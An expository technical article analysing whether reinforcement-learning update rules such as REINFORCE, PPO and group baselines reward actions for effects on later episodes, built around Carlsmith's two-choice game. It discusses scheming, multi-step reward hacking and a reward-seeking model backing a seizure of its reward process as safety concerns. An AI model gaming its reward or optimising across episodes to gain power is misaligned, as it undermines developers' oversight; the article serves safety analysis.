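# Checking that reinforcement learning does not reward a model for its effects on later episodes

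## What does it mean for training to reward effects on later episodes?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. It chooses actions using its policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. Training updates the parameters many times. For each update, the training algorithm gathers some behaviour with its rewards, computes a gradient (the direction in which a small change to the parameters would make actions followed by high reward more likely), and moves the parameters a little in that direction. The full procedure that turns behaviour and rewards into a change in the parameters is called the update rule.

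Designers divide the agent's behaviour into episodes, which are stretches, such as one game of chess or one task, that they treat and reward as a unit. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the policy is the language model itself, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete response. The model typically receives a single reward at the end of the response, such as a 1 if its answer to a maths problem is correct. Designers commonly give later reward the same weight as earlier reward within a response, so an early token gets full credit for any later reward it made possible.

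An agent's actions can also affect later episodes. For example, an agent might leave a file on a shared machine, or shift a user's tastes, and so make the next episode easier. If training makes such an action more likely because it helped in the next episode, then training rewards effects on later episodes. The usual description of reinforcement learning, that a model gets reward for what happens within one episode, would then be wrong for that training process. Whether it is wrong depends on the details of the update rule.

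### The two-choice game

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later, offers a small game that isolates the problem. An agent plays once a day, and each day counts as one episode. It can take 1 point for itself, or it can give 10 points to the next day's agent. Borrowing the names from the prisoner's dilemma, taking the point is defecting and giving the points is cooperating. The agent chooses without seeing what happened the day before. Its reward for the day is then:

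| | Cooperates today | Defects today |
|---|---|---|
| Good start (cooperation yesterday) | 10 | 11 |
| Bad start (defection yesterday) | 0 | 1 |

In both rows, defecting earns 1 point more that day than cooperating, but over many days cooperating earns more. An agent that cooperates with probability p each day earns an average of 10p from the previous day's cooperation and 1 − p from its own defection that day, or 1 + 9p in total. Constant defection therefore earns 1 point a day and constant cooperation earns 10. Training that responds only to an action's effect on the same day's reward will push p down, because any increase in p lowers that reward by the same amount. Training that also credits the action with the next day's 10 points will push p up.

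Carlsmith thinks that for at least some algorithms, and perhaps by default, reinforcement learning need not end in cooperation, even though a habit of giving up one point today for ten tomorrow collects far more reward over the whole run. He bases this on conversations with people who know reinforcement learning better than he does, and he calls his own understanding of the reason hazy.

### The episode designers pick and the episode training uses

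Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the natural-seeming unit that the designers call an episode and give reward at the end of, such as a chess game or a chat with a user. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training pressures the model to optimise. Training penalises a model for ignoring consequences of its actions that fall within that span, but not for ignoring later ones. If some algorithm teaches the agent in the two-choice game to cooperate for the sake of the next day's points, the incentivized episode is longer than a day, even if the designers call each day an episode.

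The incentivized episode cannot be longer than the training run, because no update can respond to events after the last update. If training starts on 1 January and ends on 1 July, the incentivized episode can last at most six months. It could be almost any length within that limit, and what the designers call an episode does not determine its length.

Training can reward a model over a longer span than the one researchers call an episode. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to learn from experience by giving them three attempts at the same task, with the record of earlier attempts still in context. They call each attempt an episode, and the environment resets between attempts. But the reward is the number of successes across all three, and the update compares whole three-attempt sequences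 with one another. A model can therefore gain by using its first attempt to find out how the task works, even if it fails that attempt as a result. The incentivized episode covers at least three of what the paper calls episodes. The researchers intended this, and it is clear from the reward formula. The mismatch is easier to miss in Carlsmith's example, where someone calls the prediction of a single token an "episode". That label would mislead them, because ordinary language-model training also shapes the computation at one token to help with later tokens.

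His definition requires the consequences to occur first and then causally affect the gradients. Suppose the model acts at time 1, the action yields gold coins at time 5, and the update at time 6 depends on how many coins arrived. This case meets the requirement. If a supervisor instead forecasts at time 2 how many coins the action will bring, and the update at time 3 reflects the forecast, the requirement is not met, even if the forecast is so good that the two updates are identical.

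Some methods depend on this difference. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) optimise each step of a task only for that step's own reward, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The model can therefore learn far-sighted behaviour while the incentivized episode, on Carlsmith's definition, stays one step long. Farquhar and colleagues found that when approval depended on observed outcomes instead of a forecast, the model could again learn multi-step reward hacking, meaning a series of steps that together earn high reward in a way the designers would not want. This happened even though the algorithm still optimised each step only for its immediate reward.

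### Why anyone checks

Some safety arguments already depend on the training horizon. Carlsmith suggests that training on shorter tasks may be a fairly simple way to reduce the risk of scheming, his term for AI systems gaming their training to gain power later. He also points out that if episodes are as long as a month, a model that only wants reward has a reason to support any attempt to seize the reward process that would bring it reward within that month. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists short-horizon training, in which no update depends on outcomes past a set limit, as a possible safety measure that would somewhat reduce performance. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents because they think testing is unlikely to uncover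 the agents' dangerous tendencies. A regulator who adopted this rule would need to identify which systems plan for the long term, and their training horizon would be an obvious thing to ask about.

The developer Anthropic gave an assurance of this kind in its February 2026 risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. It argued that its training gave no significant incentive toward dangerous goals, partly because it did not use "ultra-long-horizon or real-world-facing tasks" and its training environments were generally too narrow to encourage power-seeking. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that it knows of no satisfactory, precise definition of narrowness. Instead, it gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, the full training codebase and had it score each environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or broad optimisation of the outside world. No environment scored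 above 18, excluding a few where the grader failed to run.

This is a sensible check, but the scoring questions cover the task, its goals and its grading, not whether reward from one episode can strengthen an action in another. A collection of short, narrow tasks could score close to zero even if the update rule used reward from each task to strengthen actions in the previous one. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic made the modest claim that it was "somewhat unlikely" that the training processes in question had produced unknown pervasive misalignment. An assurance that a model trained only on short horizons is only as reliable as the developer's knowledge of which horizon the training used.

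### Carlsmith's puzzle

Carlsmith thinks a simple algorithm would treat the day as the incentivized episode because each day's update favours defecting. On the first day the agent has no benefactor, so defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. The next day may start well or badly, but defecting earns 1 more than cooperating either way. The update never favours "whatever policy led me to this episode". Carlsmith compares this with causal decision theory, on which a rational agent weighs what its act will cause and disregards what the act is merely evidence of.

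He raises a doubt in the same footnote. Suppose the strength of an update is proportional to how far the reward exceeded expectation, as it is in many algorithms. Suppose also that the agent cannot tell which kind of start it has had, and that the two kinds are equally likely. Cooperating then has an expected reward of 5 (half of 10 plus half of 0), and defecting has one of 6 (half of 11 plus half of 1).

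After a good start, the agent actually receives 10 or 11. Both figures are higher than either expectation, so the update strengthens whatever the agent did. After a bad start it receives 0 or 1, and the update weakens whatever it did. Good starts follow days on which the agent cooperated, so a policy that leans toward cooperation will get more of them. Carlsmith thinks the update might then reinforce the behaviour that led to the good starts, "at least initially". He says he would want to understand the training process in much greater depth before he could verify that it contains no incentive to optimise across episodes.

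The worry can be answered for the simplest algorithms, because a good start raises the reward of both actions equally, and under the right conditions that increase cancels out on average. But the footnote leaves one of those conditions open. It gives an expected reward for each action, 5 and 6, without specifying whether the algorithm subtracts the figure for the action taken or a single figure for both.

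### Two tests

Taken literally, Carlsmith's definition is too broad to apply to the puzzle. It refers to gradients that are causally sensitive to an action's consequences. Cooperating on Monday adds 10 points to Tuesday's reward, and the algorithm computes Tuesday's update from that reward, so some gradient is sensitive to Monday's action under practically any method, including methods that teach the agent to defect. The definition should instead depend on which action the extra 10 points strengthen. Carlsmith acknowledges that a precise definition might get tricky and encourages others to attempt one. Two tests provide much of the missing precision.

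The credit test checks whether the training update for a single action depends on what that action causes after the episode ends. The test varies only those later effects and holds fixed everything up to the end of the episode. In the game, Monday's gift could be worth 10 points, nothing, or minus 50. If training encourages or discourages Monday's choice by the same amount in all three cases, that choice gets no credit for what happens on Tuesday.

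The drift test concerns training as a whole. It compares the average direction in which training moves the parameters of the same policy in two versions of the environment, one where effects pass between episodes and one where they do not. In the game, gifts arrive in the first version and vanish on the way in the second.

A method can pass the credit test and fail the drift test. For example, an algorithm might keep a running average of the reward that came with each action and mostly pick the action with the higher average. It counts only same-day reward, so Monday's choice gets no credit for Tuesday's reward. But such an agent tends to repeat itself. If its choice matches the previous day's on nine days out of ten, then nine in ten of its cooperative days begin with a gift, and the average for cooperating is 9. Only one in ten of its defecting days begins with a gift, so the average for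 defecting is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. Cooperating has a much higher average, although on any given day it earns one point less than defecting. Without the gifts the averages would be 0 and 1, and the algorithm would favour defecting. The effects between episodes have therefore reversed the direction of training, even though no action received credit for what it caused later. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) saw an algorithm of this family settle into cooperation in some of their runs.

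The drift test is also not enough by itself, because it can give a false alarm. Suppose a model's answers in one episode affect which problems it gets in the next, and it starts to get more geometry problems. The average direction of training will change because the model is practising more geometry, even though it was never rewarded for causing that shift. A difference in drift therefore needs an explanation, and the credit test narrows down where to look.

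### Present, hidden, revealed, pursued

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike also define terms that separate several claims people conflate when they say training "incentivises" something. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would increase performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if the learner would not. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

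Their leading example is a system that recommends news articles and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. Some kinds of users are easier to predict than others, so the system has an incentive to drive the less predictable ones off the site. This incentive can stay hidden if the algorithm doesn't account for how its recommendations change who visits later. Even once the incentive is revealed, the system may not pursue it, because which articles repel which users is too hard to learn.

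In the two-choice game the incentive to cooperate is always present, because average reward is 1 + 9p. We can tell whether an agent pursues it by counting how often the agent cooperates. It is harder to establish whether a training method reveals the incentive, which is what the credit and drift tests are meant to do. Krueger and colleagues warn that behaviour alone is weak evidence on this point, because an agent that fails to cooperate may be too small, undertrained or unlucky. They therefore built very simple environments, where they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive its training revealed.

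Hiding an incentive is also weaker than forbidding the behaviour. A recommender with no incentive to change its audience may still change it by accident, and a model may form goals that outlast the episode for reasons unrelated to this kind of credit. Krueger and colleagues stress that a seemingly innocuous change to the learning algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive, even if the reward stays the same.

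## Does the basic policy-gradient update reward such effects?

The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, does not reward an action for its effects on later episodes if five conditions hold. In the two-choice game, its average update favors defecting equally strongly after a good start and after a bad one. The proof is short, but many changes that engineers make to REINFORCE in practice invalidate one of its steps.

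### Deriving the update

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name REINFORCE to a family of learning rules for networks that choose their outputs at random. To derive the rule, fix the opening situation of one episode. Let π(a) be the probability that the policy gives to action a, and r(a) the reward that follows. Expected reward is the sum of π(a) × r(a) over all possible actions. Only the probabilities depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient of expected reward is

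Σ r(a) × ∇π(a)

where Σ means a sum over actions and ∇ means the gradient with respect to the parameters.

The agent can't compute this sum, because it takes only one action per episode and sees only the reward for that action. An identity from calculus gets around the problem: ∇π(a) = π(a) × ∇log π(a). Substituting it gives

Σ π(a) × r(a) × ∇log π(a)

which is an average over the policy's own actions. A single action drawn from the policy therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient: the reward received, multiplied by ∇log π(a) for the action taken. That second factor is the score. It is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more likely.

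REINFORCE also subtracts a baseline, an estimate of expected reward, so the full rule is

change in parameters = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × score

Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged because the score averages to zero over the policy's own actions:

Σ π(a) × ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities always sum to 1, so raising some must lower others by the same total. Any quantity that multiplies the score but is independent of the present action therefore adds nothing to the average update. This applies to both the baseline and the 10 points that yesterday's cooperation brings.

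### Working through the two-choice game

The following figures come from applying Williams's rule to the game. They are calculations, not results from his paper.

Let q be the probability of defecting and p = 1 − q the probability of cooperating. The policy has one parameter, the log-odds of defecting, log(q/p). The score is p when the agent defects and −q when it cooperates, so its average is q × p + p × (−q) = 0.

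Write the day's reward as G + D, where G is the gift from yesterday (10 or 0) and D is the point for defecting today (1 or 0). With baseline b, and leaving out the learning rate, the average update after a given start is

q × p × (G + 1 − b) + p × (−q) × (G − b) = pq

The average update is pq toward defecting. It does not depend on the size of the gift (G), how common good starts are (b), or whether the agent knows which start it had.

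The gradient of long-run reward points the other way, toward cooperating. Average reward is 1 + 9p, and raising the parameter lowers p at a rate of pq, so the gradient is −9pq. When the agent defects half the time, REINFORCE moves the parameter by +0.25 on average, while the long-run gradient is −2.25.

The individual updates show what happens to Carlsmith's worry that good starts might reinforce the behaviour that led to them. At q = ½ and with a baseline of 5.5, which is the average reward, the updates are:

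| | Agent defects | Agent cooperates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good start | 5.5 × 0.5 = +2.75 | 4.5 × (−0.5) = −2.25 | +0.25 |
| Bad start | −4.5 × 0.5 = −2.25 | −5.5 × (−0.5) = +2.75 | +0.25 |

Carlsmith is right that a good start strengthens whatever the agent did, but it strengthens defecting slightly more than cooperating. A bad start weakens defecting slightly less than it weakens cooperating.

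The result also holds for a policy that already leans toward cooperation. Suppose the agent cooperates nine days in ten and the baseline is its average reward, 9.1. After a good start, the parameter moves 0.09 toward cooperating each time the agent cooperates and 1.71 toward defecting each time it defects. The average movement is 0.1 × 1.71 − 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.09 toward defecting, which is again pq. Cooperating is reinforced more often, but the score is small for a common action and large for a rare one, which exactly offsets the difference in frequency.

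These are averages, and the gifts add a lot of noise. Without gifts, at q = ½ and with a baseline of 0.5, every update is +0.25. With gifts, each update is either +2.75 or −2.25, with a standard deviation of 2.5. It would take about 400 recorded episodes for the measured average to be two standard errors above zero. Noise can also affect where a run ends up. Williams notes that one simple two-action version of REINFORCE always moves toward the better action on average, yet always has some chance of settling on the worse one. So a single run that ends in cooperation is weak evidence that training rewarded cooperation.

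### Five conditions

| Condition | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| An action's score multiplies only its own episode's reward | Keeps the next day's 10 points out of the update for cooperating |
| The baseline does not depend on the action taken | Lets the baseline multiply an average score of zero |
| The agent draws each action afresh, given its parameters and what it sees | Makes the score average to zero after good starts and after bad starts separately |
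| The update is linear in the reward until averaging | Lets the gift separate from the rest of the reward and cancel by itself |
| Nothing selects parameters by later results | Makes the average update the whole story, since no other process decides which parameters survive |

Williams states the condition on the baseline. He also requires the learning rate to depend only on the parameters and time, which rules out one way of making the update non-linear. Baselines that differ by action and updates that rescale the reward are common enough to need separate treatment.

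The restriction to the episode's own reward depends on what counts as an episode. Williams also gave an episodic version of REINFORCE, which adds up the scores of all the actions in an episode and multiplies the sum by the episode's reward. Suppose engineers treated k days of the game as one episode and used the total reward for those days. Every choice except the last day's would then get credit for the gift it sent, and the average update per day would be

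pq × (1 − 10(k − 1)/k)

With k = 1 this is +pq. With k = 2 it is −4pq, so merging even two days makes training favour cooperation. As k grows, it approaches the long-run gradient of −9pq.

### Randomness that carries over between episodes

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) formalize drawing actions afresh in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*. They write each action as a function of the current state and a noise term, with all the noise terms independent of one another. A program that samples actions can violate this independence without anyone intending it to.

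Suppose the program generates a number between 0 and 1 each day, and the agent defects if the number is below q. If an engineer resets the random number generator to the same seed at the start of every episode, perhaps to make runs repeatable, the program generates the same number every day. The agent then repeats its choice until training moves q past that number. Across all possible seeds, the agent still defects with probability q and the score still averages to zero. But after a good start the score no longer averages to zero. It is always −q, because the agent cooperated yesterday and so will cooperate again today.

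More generally, let ρ be the correlation between the agent's choices on successive days, and let the algorithm go on computing the score from q. The average update becomes

pq × (1 − 10ρ)

A correlation of 0.1 between consecutive days' choices cancels the push toward defecting, and any higher correlation reverses it. A sampler would have a correlation of 0.1 if it repeated yesterday's choice on one day in ten and drew afresh on the other nine. With perfect correlation, the average update is −9pq, which equals the gradient of long-run reward. At q = ½ and with a baseline of 5.5, an agent that keeps defecting gets 1 point a day, while one that keeps cooperating gets 10. Each update weakens defecting by 2.25 in the first case and strengthens cooperating by 2.25 in the second.

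The correlation has to exceed the gain from defecting divided by the value of the gift. In the similar game that Krueger and colleagues used, defecting gains half a point and cooperating gives one point to the next round, so the correlation would have to exceed 0.5. They describe the same mechanism informally when discussing other learning methods.

This failure passes the credit test because no action's update depends on what happens the next day. It fails the drift test because the average update would still be +pq without the gifts. Training rewards cooperating because cooperating is evidence of a gift the day before.

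A cooperative policy gets more good starts even when every draw is fresh, because the policy persists from one day to the next. This does no harm in REINFORCE, because the score compares each action with the probability that the current policy gave it. An algorithm that only keeps a running average of the reward for each action can come to favour cooperation because it lacks this comparison.

Memory that persists between episodes causes the same problem if it affects the agent's choice but the algorithm leaves it out when computing the action's probability. Including the memory in that calculation avoids the problem. Suppose the agent leaves itself a note each day, reads it the next morning, and cooperates more often after some notes than after others. If the algorithm computes the score from the probability of defecting given the note, the score averages to zero for each note separately.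 The average update then favours defecting after every note, even though the notes are correlated with good starts.

### Why the stated objective is not enough

A developer might say that a training process maximises expected reward per episode. In the two-choice game, this could mean expected reward over a fixed mix of good and bad starts, whose gradient is +pq, or expected reward over the starts that the policy itself brings about, whose gradient is −9pq and so points in the opposite direction.

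Williams proved that REINFORCE follows the gradient of expected reward on average, assuming that the environment picks each input independently, from probabilities that do not change over time. His proof first shows that the average update is right for any given input, then averages over inputs. The second step requires that the probability of each input not depend on the parameter being adjusted. The first step holds in the game, but the second fails because changing the parameter changes how often good starts occur. Without its assumptions, the theorem would imply that REINFORCE learns to cooperate.

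Some common updates do not follow the gradient of any objective. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, studied algorithms that discount later reward within an episode, so that a reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its value, where γ is between 0 and 1. The correct gradient of total discounted reward discounts the rewards that follow each action and also multiplies the whole update for an action taken at step t by γ^t. Many implementations leave out the γ^t factor.

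Nota and Thomas proved that for every γ below 1 there are tasks in which the resulting average update is not the gradient of any function. In their example, the agent makes two decisions, each controlled by a separate parameter, and earns a reward of 1 only if it picks the right action both times. Let f and g be the probabilities of picking the right action at the first and second decision, and let f′ and g′ be their derivatives with respect to the corresponding parameters. The update for the first parameter is γ × f′ × g, and the update for the second is f × g′. If these updates were the gradient of a single function, the derivative of the first update with respect to the second parameter would equal the derivative of the second update with respect to the first. These derivatives are γ × f′ × g′ and f′ × g′, which differ unless γ = 1.

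Such an update can also lead to the worst possible policy. In another of their examples, a single parameter controls the agent's choices throughout the episode and γ is 0, so each action gets credit only for its immediate reward. Always choosing the first action yields rewards of 1, −2 and then 100, while always choosing the second yields −1, 2 and then −100. The 4-point difference at the second decision outweighs the 2-point difference at the first, and the algorithm ignores how the second decision affects which later state the agent reaches. Training therefore drives the agent toward always choosing the second action, which is the worst policy whether one counts only the first reward or the total.

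Nota and Thomas reviewed eight algorithms from a popular software library and found that all eight left out the outer discount. Only one of the eight papers that introduced these algorithms mentioned the omission. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased approximation to the gradient of undiscounted reward, and notes that people have often mistaken it for the gradient of the discounted objective.

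The theorem has limits, which Nota and Thomas spelled out when they revised the paper in October 2026. It applies to average updates on fresh data, so an algorithm could still follow the gradient of a temporary objective built from one fixed batch. The problem disappears when γ = 1, a common choice for language models, and when an episode has only one step. Omitting the factor also does not carry credit from one episode to the next. The result matters here because it shows that published, widely used algorithms can fail to follow the gradient of their stated objectives, so an auditor needs the update rule itself.

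### Reused data

REINFORCE assumes that each update uses actions drawn from the current policy, but language-model training often departs from this. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) lists stores of old data, machines that collect data while others update the model, and the computation needed to generate new responses after every update as common reasons.

Suppose the agent collected its data when it defected with probability q₀, and training has since moved that probability to q. The current policy's score, averaged over the old actions, is then q₀ − q instead of zero. A gift of 10 points therefore adds 10(q₀ − q) to the average update after a good start, and this pulls the policy back toward the one that collected the data. This is close to what Carlsmith feared, because good starts now reinforce the policy that was in use when they occurred.

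Over all starts together, the average update is

p₀q₀ + m(q₀ − q)

where p₀ = 1 − q₀ and m is the amount by which average reward in the data exceeds the baseline. Training on the old data begins at q = q₀, so the first step still favours defecting. If the baseline equals the average reward, m is zero and the push toward defecting continues. If the baseline is too low, the pull back grows as q moves away and can stop the movement early. With q₀ = ½ and a baseline of zero, repeated steps on one large batch stop when q reaches about 0.55. Without the gifts, they would carry on toward constant defection. The gifts slow the learning of defection here, without making cooperation the favoured action.

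So the baseline is no longer harmless when the data is old. Cao and colleagues show that shifting it by a constant can then make training more cautious about responses that the data covers poorly. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) finds that a baseline leaves standard REINFORCE unbiased but changes training on old data with capped weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) points out that plain REINFORCE on badly distributed data can settle on an inferior policy if nothing limits the size of the updates.

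### Importance weights

The standard correction multiplies each old sample by an importance weight, the probability of the action under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. In the game, this weighting brings the average score back to zero after each kind of start, and the average update is again pq.

The exact correction weights a whole response by the product of the ratios for all its tokens. As Cao and colleagues explain, the variance of that product typically grows exponentially with the length of the response, so popular methods keep only the ratio for the current action. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, shows that this leaves out a correction for how often the current policy would reach each state, and that the resulting bias grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. Siboni measured the bias in a test small enough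 to compute exactly, with sequences of six tokens. At the largest policy change tested, the common method's update had a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with the true gradient, where 1 would mean the same direction.

Leaving out that correction at the boundary between episodes is the right choice for someone who wants training to ignore later episodes. Old data contains good starts in the proportion p₀, while the current policy would produce them in the proportion p. Siboni's method works within a single episode, where it reweights later decisions and also credits the earlier actions that led to them. If someone extended it across the boundary in the two-choice game to correct the starts too, the weight on Tuesday's reward would include the ratio for Monday's action. Differentiating that ratio multiplies Monday's score by Tuesday's reward, and the average update becomes −9pq.

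### PPO and clipping

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes several gradient steps on each batch and limits how much its objective can improve as the policy moves away from the old one. According to *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), modern training pipelines for language models adopt PPO's objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the limit, called clipping. Once an action with a positive advantage has become a set fraction (typically 20%) more likely than under the old policy, that sample stops contributing to the gradient. A sample with a negative advantage stops contributing once its action has become less likely by the same fraction.

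Clipping made a large difference when Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with a 20% clipping limit and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty on large changes.

The clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient at the old policy, so in the game PPO's first step on a new batch has the same average direction as REINFORCE, provided the advantages satisfy the same conditions. Later steps can differ. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes PPO as a correct policy-gradient step followed by increasingly biased ones. It proves that the size of the bias is at most a constant times the distance the parameters have moved since data collection, but this bound does not determine the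 bias's direction.

In an extreme case, the error reverses the direction of learning. Suppose each batch contains one episode, training continues until it reaches the clipping limit, and the baseline lies between 1 and 10. After a good start, the advantage is positive whichever action the agent took, so training makes that action 20% more likely; after a bad start, the advantage is negative, so training makes the action 20% less likely. The extra point for defecting has no effect, because only the sign of the advantage matters.

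If the agent cooperates 70% of the time, a good start raises the probability of cooperating by 0.14 when the agent cooperates, and raises the probability of defecting by only 0.06 when it defects. After a bad start, the same amounts apply in reverse. Good starts are more common, so the net effect is a fall of 0.032 in the probability of defecting per batch. In general the average change in q is

−ε(p − q)²

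where ε is the clipping limit and both actions have room to reach it. This is never positive, so the agent drifts toward cooperation unless it is choosing each action exactly half the time. Without gifts, and with a baseline between 0 and 1, the same procedure would raise the probability of defecting by 0.116 per batch in the example. PPO passes the credit test in this case and fails the drift test. The cause is the loss of linearity: clipping discards the size of the advantage before averaging can cancel the gift.

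If a large batch contains good and bad starts in their usual proportions, each gradient step averages over them before any sample reaches its clipping limit. The effects of the starts cancel, and the probability of defecting rises until clipping stops it. The reversal therefore requires small batches, or batches in which most episodes start the same way, and enough gradient steps for clipping to affect the updates.

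How often clipping matters depends on how far each round of training moves the policy. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) proves that the share of samples reaching the clipping range is at most √(2 × KL) divided by the clipping limit, where KL is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the old and new policies. In one of Schulman and colleagues' robot tasks, the first round of training produced a KL divergence of about 0.02. With a 20% clipping limit, the formula then gives a maximum of about 100%, so every sample could reach the range. The KL divergence would have to fall to 0.0002 for the formula to guarantee that no more than a tenth of the samples reach it.

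## Can comparing rewards with an expected reward bring such effects back in?

Carlsmith's doubt was about updates proportional to surprise, which is the amount by which a reward exceeds the expected reward. In the two-choice game, such updates do not favour cooperation as long as the algorithm subtracts the same expected reward whichever action the agent takes. Some common ways of computing the expected reward violate this condition, and some common ways of rescaling updates can favour cooperation even when the condition holds.

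### The puzzle solved

In Carlsmith's case, where the agent cooperates half the time and expects a reward of 5.5, REINFORCE's updates average 0.25 toward defecting after either kind of start. Good starts produce large updates toward both cooperating and defecting, but these cancel out on average, except for the effect of the one point that defecting adds.

Good starts don't reinforce cooperation even before the algorithm has learned what to expect, though Carlsmith suspected that they might "at least initially". A good start gives updates of +5.5 and −5 if the algorithm begins by expecting 0, and −44.5 and +45 if it begins by expecting 100. The average is +0.25 in both cases.

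The footnote gives two expected rewards, 5 for cooperating and 6 for defecting. Suppose the algorithm subtracts the figure for the action the agent took. The surprise is then +5 after every good start and −5 after every bad one, whatever the agent did. After either start, the update is equally likely to be +2.5 or −2.5, so on average training does not change the policy. On this reading too, good starts do not reinforce cooperation, but the subtraction also removes the incentive to defect.

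### Which expectations depend on the action

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the exact condition for language models. A baseline may be random and may depend on the prompt, but given the prompt it must be independent of the response it is used to judge. In the game, the baseline must be independent of today's choice, given today's start. The usual baselines compare as follows, with b for the expectation and subscripts C and D for cooperating and defecting:

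| Baseline | Can it depend on the action being judged? | Average update in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | No | pq |
| Running average of earlier rewards | No | pq |
| Learned value of the start | Only if its inputs or its fitting reveal the action | pq |
| Separate expectation for each action | Yes | pq(1 + b_C − b_D) |
| Average of the other attempts in a group of N | Only if attempts affect one another | pq |
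| Mean of the whole group | Yes, but this only shrinks the update | pq(N − 1)/N |
| Group mean, then division by the group's spread | Yes, through both | Toward defecting, but no longer a fixed multiple of pq |

A running average includes the gifts that earlier cooperation brought. Those gifts are settled before the agent chooses today, so they shift the surprise of both actions by the same amount. Some code adds today's reward to the average before subtracting the average from that reward. If today's reward has a weight of 10% in the average, every surprise shrinks by 10% and keeps the same direction.

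A learned value of the start is the best of these baselines in the game. A second network, often called a critic, takes the start of the episode as input and predicts the episode's reward. At q = ½, the correct predictions are 10.5 after a good start and 0.5 after a bad one. Every update is then +0.25, so the gifts add no noise. The critic's input may include information that the agent doesn't have, but it must not include anything recorded after the agent's choice that reveals the choice.

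Separate expectations for each action distort training more when the algorithm estimates them from a period in which the policy changed. Suppose the agent cooperated on 90 of its first 100 days and on 10 of the next 100, and start quality fell along with cooperation. Most of its cooperative days came in the period with many gifts, so the average reward is 8.2 on cooperative days and 2.8 on defecting days. The average update becomes 6.4pq. The expected reward for cooperating is then so high that a typical cooperative day falls short of it, and training pushes toward defecting more than six times as hard as it should. Carlsmith feared the opposite effect, but earlier episodes are still affecting the direction of training.

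### When the code computes something else

Action-dependent baselines are legitimate if the algorithm adds back the term they remove, which is the gradient of the expected baseline. In the example above, that gradient is −5.4pq, and adding it to 6.4pq restores pq.

*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) examined the code behind several papers that had reported large gains from such baselines. One method, Q-Prop, was presented as unbiased, but its code divided the surprise term by the standard deviation of the batch without dividing the correction term to match, which introduced a bias. Tucker and colleagues ran the released code, a repaired version and TRPO, an ordinary policy-gradient method, with ten random seeds each. On two simulated robots, the released code did best and the repaired version did about as well as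 TRPO, so the reported gains had come from the bias. On a simpler balancing task, there was almost no difference between the three.

That mistake could reverse which choice training favours in the two-choice game. Suppose the agent defects on 90% of days and the algorithm still uses the expectations of 8.2 and 2.8. The standard deviation of the surprise is about 3.6. Dividing only the first term by it gives 1.8pq, and adding the undivided correction of −5.4pq gives −3.6pq. Training would then favour cooperation, although the published formula, correctly coded, favours defecting.

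A second codebase fitted its baseline to a batch of data and then used the updated baseline on the same batch. Tucker and colleagues point out that a powerful enough network can fit the batch's rewards exactly, leaving no difference between rewards and baseline to learn from. In their tests, the biased version did best on one robot, but biased versions were unstable on the other. They also traced a reported variance reduction of up to six orders of magnitude to a poorly trained value function. An ordinary baseline that depended only on the state reduced variance by a comparable amount.

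Language-model training has similar discrepancies. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined several popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divide the loss by response length, which the PPO objective doesn't do. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length. This error, like the missing outer discount that Nota and Thomas found, doesn't carry credit between episodes.

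### Averaging over other attempts

Training a critic as large as the policy takes a lot of compute, so many developers use group baselines instead. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the others'. The best-known version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

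A simpler related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), compares each attempt's reward with the mean reward of the other attempts and does not divide the difference. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) proves that this baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The proof requires the attempts to be independent, so that the other attempts' rewards carry no information about this attempt's action and the action's score still averages to zero.

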